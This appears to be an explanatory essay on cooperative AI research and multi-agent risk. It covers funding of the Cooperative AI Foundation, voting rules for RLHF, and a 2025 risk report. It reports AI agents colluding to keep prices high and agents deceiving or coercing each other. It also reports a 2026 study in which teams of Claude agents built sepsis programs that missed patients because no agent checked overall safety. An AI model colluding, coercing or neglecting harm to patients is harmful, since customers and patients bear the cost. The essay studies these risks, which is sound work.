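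Six of the thirteen trustees and advisers listed on the foundation's website work at Google DeepMind: Dafoe, Graepel, Hughes, Jaques, Leibo and Larson. Google DeepMind builds AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the research findings. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, which puts some distance between Google DeepMind and the process, but the funders consider applications jointly and each can attach its own conditions to an award. Larson's name does not appear in the announcement or the guidelines.

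The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's home page showed none in mid-November. Brigit Goebelbecker, previously of the UK's AI Security Institute, was due to become the foundation's first chief executive in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

### When cooperative skills do harm

Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them harm others. For example, if the pricing programs of two rival shops learn to cooperate, they can keep prices high at customers' expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges on its website that a system that understands other agents well can use that understanding to deceive or manipulate them, and that an agent able to make binding promises can also make binding threats.

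Suppose agent A demands 4 from agent B and threatens to do 10 worth of damage if B refuses. A would lose 2 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so B can safely refuse unless A can bind itself to go ahead. If A can, B gives in, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. But if B has also bound itself never to give in to threats, A does the damage and they lose a total of 12.

The same power to commit raises the players' combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 4, from 2 to 6. If three in four encounters were prisoner's dilemmas and the fourth was a failed threat of this kind, the gains and losses would cancel out. If failed threats were more common than that, a technology for making commitments would do more harm than good.

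The foundation's answer is "differential progress". It wants to fund research that advances abilities that raise welfare across a wide range of situations more than it advances abilities that are equally useful for deception or coercion. At a foundation seminar in March 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin discussed how to measure the difference. As the example shows, such a measure depends on which situations AI agents will meet and how well potential victims can defend themselves, and both are largely unknown.

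The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to work on part of the problem in 2025 and 2026. She is to develop practical ways to measure the abilities that make AI systems good at coercion, and to model the risks at different levels of ability. The foundation notes in its summary of the project that some of these abilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. In November 2026 Chandler Smith and Qi Guo gave a foundation seminar on a related question, how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

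Differential progress is a reasonable way to choose between projects, but it only partly answers the objection. It works best where harmful use is unlikely, as with research on voting rules, which offers little to someone who wants to make threats. Some research on commitment may also qualify. Nathaniel Sauerberg's March 2026 seminar, for example, covered "safe Pareto improvements", arrangements that leave every party at least as well off however their later bargaining turns out.

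The principle gives much less guidance on the general skills of understanding others and making commitments, two of the four capabilities in the 2020 paper. Hatz's measurements could show when a system has become dangerous, but they can't separate cooperation from coercion where both rely on the same abilities. A developer could also use her tests to make a system more coercive, and the foundation can't control who uses the research once it is public.

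## Larson's research and the turn to multi-agent risk, 2022 to 2026

In the abstract for a 2023 talk at Waterloo, Larson placed projects from her research group under the "umbrella term" of cooperative AI (Larson 2023, *Applied Math Colloquium*). During this period she worked with students and colleagues on how AI agents learn in teams and on how to combine people's preferences. She also advised on a 2025 report about the harm that AI systems can cause when they interact.

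### Teams with partly selfish members

Researchers often get learning agents to cooperate by making them share all their rewards. That may be impossible when the agents come from different manufacturers or work alongside people, since some will put their own goals first. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), David Radke, Larson and Tim Brecht tested how much self-interest a group can tolerate. Larson and Brecht were Radke's doctoral supervisors. The paper appeared at AAMAS in 2023.

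Each agent in their model has a "credo", three weights that add up to 1 and apply to its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole system's average reward. Suppose an agent earns 10, its team averages 6 and the system averages 4. With weights of 0.2 on itself, 0.8 on its team and 0 on the system, it learns as if it had earned 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

Radke and colleagues first used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. Agents that valued only their own reward soon defected against everyone. Agents that valued only their team's reward learned to cooperate with teammates, and nearly all of them cooperated with outsiders too, although in any single round their team lost 1 and gained nothing by it. The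 researchers suggested that strong positive feedback from playing with teammates had encouraged cooperation in general.

They then used Cleanup, a simulated world with a river and an apple orchard. Six agents in three pairs earned 1 for every apple they picked. Apples grew only if some of the agents kept the river clean, which earned them nothing. The authors tried 21 combinations of weights and ran each one eight times. These are four of the results:

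| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on system | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that shared all their rewards earned less than agents that kept a small share for themselves. With full sharing, typically four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the system's, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose by 33%.

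The sharing rule helps explain the difference. Under full sharing, an agent gets a sixth of a point for an apple whether it or another agent picks it. With the 0.2 weight on its own reward, it gets 0.2 + 0.8/6, or a third of a point, for an apple it picks itself, which gives it a clearer signal that picking apples is worthwhile. Radke and colleagues suspected that as the group sharing rewards grows, agents have more trouble learning which of their actions led to rewards.

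This result is about learning and doesn't show that selfishness is better in principle. Agents that share everything all want the highest total, so they would have no reason to reject the better division of labour if they found it, and a better learning method might find it. All the agents in a run had the same fixed weights, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one manufacturer's selfish agent joins a group of generous ones, the situation that motivated the study.

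### Voting rules for language models

Larson's work on social choice became relevant to alignment when companies began training language models on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. A second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree, the method has to combine their preferences, as a voting rule does. Dafoe and colleagues had classed alignment as a "vertical" problem, largely outside cooperative AI, but a model that serves people with conflicting wishes also raises a "horizontal" one.

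*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) argued that RLHF uses the wrong voting rule. Larson was the last of its four authors, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The paper's main example has five voters and three options. Three voters rank A first, B second and C last, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. As a result, 60% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C.

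| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival by three votes to two. But earlier research had proved that RLHF in effect ranks options by their average wins, so it favours B. If C, which nobody ranks first, were removed, A would win under either rule.

The authors proposed a rule called a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability of being chosen. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. A player wins the margin by which voters prefer her option to her opponent's. The maximal lottery is a strategy for choosing options, at random if necessary, that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In the example, a player should always name A, because it beats both B and C. If A beat B, B beat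 C and C beat A by equal margins, the game would be like rock-paper-scissors, and each option would get a probability of one third.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this rule is the solution of an existing training method called Nash learning from human feedback. The method trains a model to produce responses that people will prefer to those of any rival model. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random.

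They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2b, a small Google language model, by asking it to name a favourite colour. They trained copies of the model on 2,048 simulated comparisons, using either RLHF or a relative of Nash learning. With the preferences in the example, the RLHF model almost always gave the colour in B's position, while the other model gave the majority's choice, A. Both models gave A when C was removed. When the preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on one colour, and the other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

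The example uses one-word answers to a single question, whereas a model in ordinary conversation can give countless different responses. A group looking for a compromise might also reasonably choose B, since all five voters rank it first or second and two rank A last. If the same three people formed the majority on every question, a maximal lottery would give them their way each time. The authors acknowledged that every voting rule involves trade-offs and questioned whether comparing pairs of sentences is a good way to find out what people want.

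Larson and Marc Lanctot also used voting theory to compare AI systems. One of their papers on ranking agents won the best paper award at AAMAS in 2025, according to Larson's CV. Other researchers have continued this work. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) both cite a 2023 paper by Larson, Lanctot and others on evaluating agents.

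Larson told AIhub that some voting rules with attractive mathematical properties are hard to compute and hard to explain, even to experts. Her group had explored whether agents could get a good result from a simple rule if they first discussed their options in a carefully structured way. She said the group had not yet deployed any tools for reaching consensus.

### The 2025 report on multi-agent risk

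In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). It describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none, as when fishing fleets exhaust a shared stock. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping petrol prices high.

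The authors also listed seven factors that make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent uses private knowledge to deceive others, or a bargain fails because neither side knows what the other would accept |
| Network effects | A small error spreads through many connected agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour |
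| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop that is hard to predict or stop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or a breach spreads from one agent to others |

One of their experiments showed how miscoordination can arise even when each agent does what it has learned. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In the experiment, the American rules required drivers to move right for an ambulance approaching from behind, and the Indian rules required them to move left. A separate model described simulated road scenes to the two copies, which then chose their moves without consulting each other. The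 two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

Hammond and colleagues described this as a simple experiment that might not reflect real traffic. A company would normally train its cars on the rules of the country they drive in, and cars that could exchange messages could agree on a side. The experiment is more useful as a warning about testing, because checking each model alone against its own rules would have found nothing wrong with either.

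The report has 44 authors, grouped by the approximate size of their contribution. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation led and edited it. Larson is one of 13 advisers, the last group. She gave guidance on the sections about conflict and about information asymmetries, a topic close to her doctoral research on bidders who don't know what an item is worth. According to the report, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

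Many of the others also came from multi-agent research. Michael Wellman led the section on information asymmetries, and Nisarg Shah of the University of Toronto, who works on social choice, led the ethics section. Vincent Conitzer advised on four sections, including those on conflict and commitment. Iyad Rahwan, another adviser, had written with Larson since 2008 about designing rules for debates between self-interested agents. They worked alongside AI safety researchers such as Akbir Khan of Anthropic, who led the safety section, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI.

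In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had asked what abilities AI systems need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues instead asked how interactions between systems cause harm, including through unwanted cooperation. They drew on computer security and the study of complex systems as well as game theory, and discussed regulation and legal liability. They said little about the benefits of cooperation, the main theme of the 2020 paper.

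According to both papers, alignment alone does not prevent conflict between AI systems with different owners. Multi-agent researchers could therefore work on risk without giving up their existing theory. But most of them contributed to only one or two sections of the report, so it is better evidence that safety researchers had begun to seek their advice than that multi-agent researchers had changed their own research.

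### Larson's views and the evidence of 2026

When AIhub asked Larson which multi-agent risks were most underappreciated, in an interview published in January 2026, she said there were many and that she was not sure how to prioritise them. Comments from some of the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggest why this is difficult. One described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Another suspected that people would lose control of AI through the unforeseen behaviour of millions of interacting agents. If these experts are right, a ranking that treats multi-agent risk as a separate item will understate it.

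Among the concerns Larson named was trust and commitment, which she called "a big one" because one party often does its part only if it trusts the other to follow through, and researchers lack good ways to reason about this in multi-agent systems. She used the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the harm from misread intentions, but its players defect even when they understand each other perfectly. The ambulance experiment is a better example, since both models were trying to clear the road.

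She thought such failures could be more serious among large numbers of AI systems that react very quickly, and said that safeguards were needed. As a precedent, Hammond and colleagues cited the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Exchanges can limit such damage by halting trading when prices move too sharply, and Hammond and colleagues suggested similar enforced pauses for other systems of AI agents.

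Larson herself planned to use machine learning to find better "institutions", meaning rules that shape how agents behave, such as ways of voting or dividing resources. She had no concrete results yet, and linked the idea to the work of her former doctoral student Ben Armstrong. One difficulty is that agents adapt to whatever rules they face. For example, Hammond and colleagues cited research on Vickrey-type auctions in which automated bidders that learned from experience did not settle on bidding their true values, although that is the best strategy. A designer of learned institutions would have to test how agents behave while they are still learning, as well as work out which strategy is best in theory.

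In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when aligned agents work together. They asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

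The authors made the agents choose between two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest average cost for a program that met the first goal was $1,445.

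Teams generally made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap did not always grow with capability.

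Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's estimated advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

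This problem differs from the ones Larson emphasised because the agents had a common goal and no reason to distrust each other. Better communication did not reliably solve it. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but reviewing each other's work did not eliminate the gap. Hammond and colleagues had come closer to describing the problem in their section on ethics, where they warned that responsibility can become unclear when several systems act together, as it does among human bystanders.

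The most reliable remedy was an institution in Larson's sense, though a simple one that the researchers designed by hand. The manager listed the safety requirements in a document and made one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level of safety with every model. It works because the whole team answers to one manager, but the online markets that the 2026 funding call addresses have no manager to appoint a safety lead.
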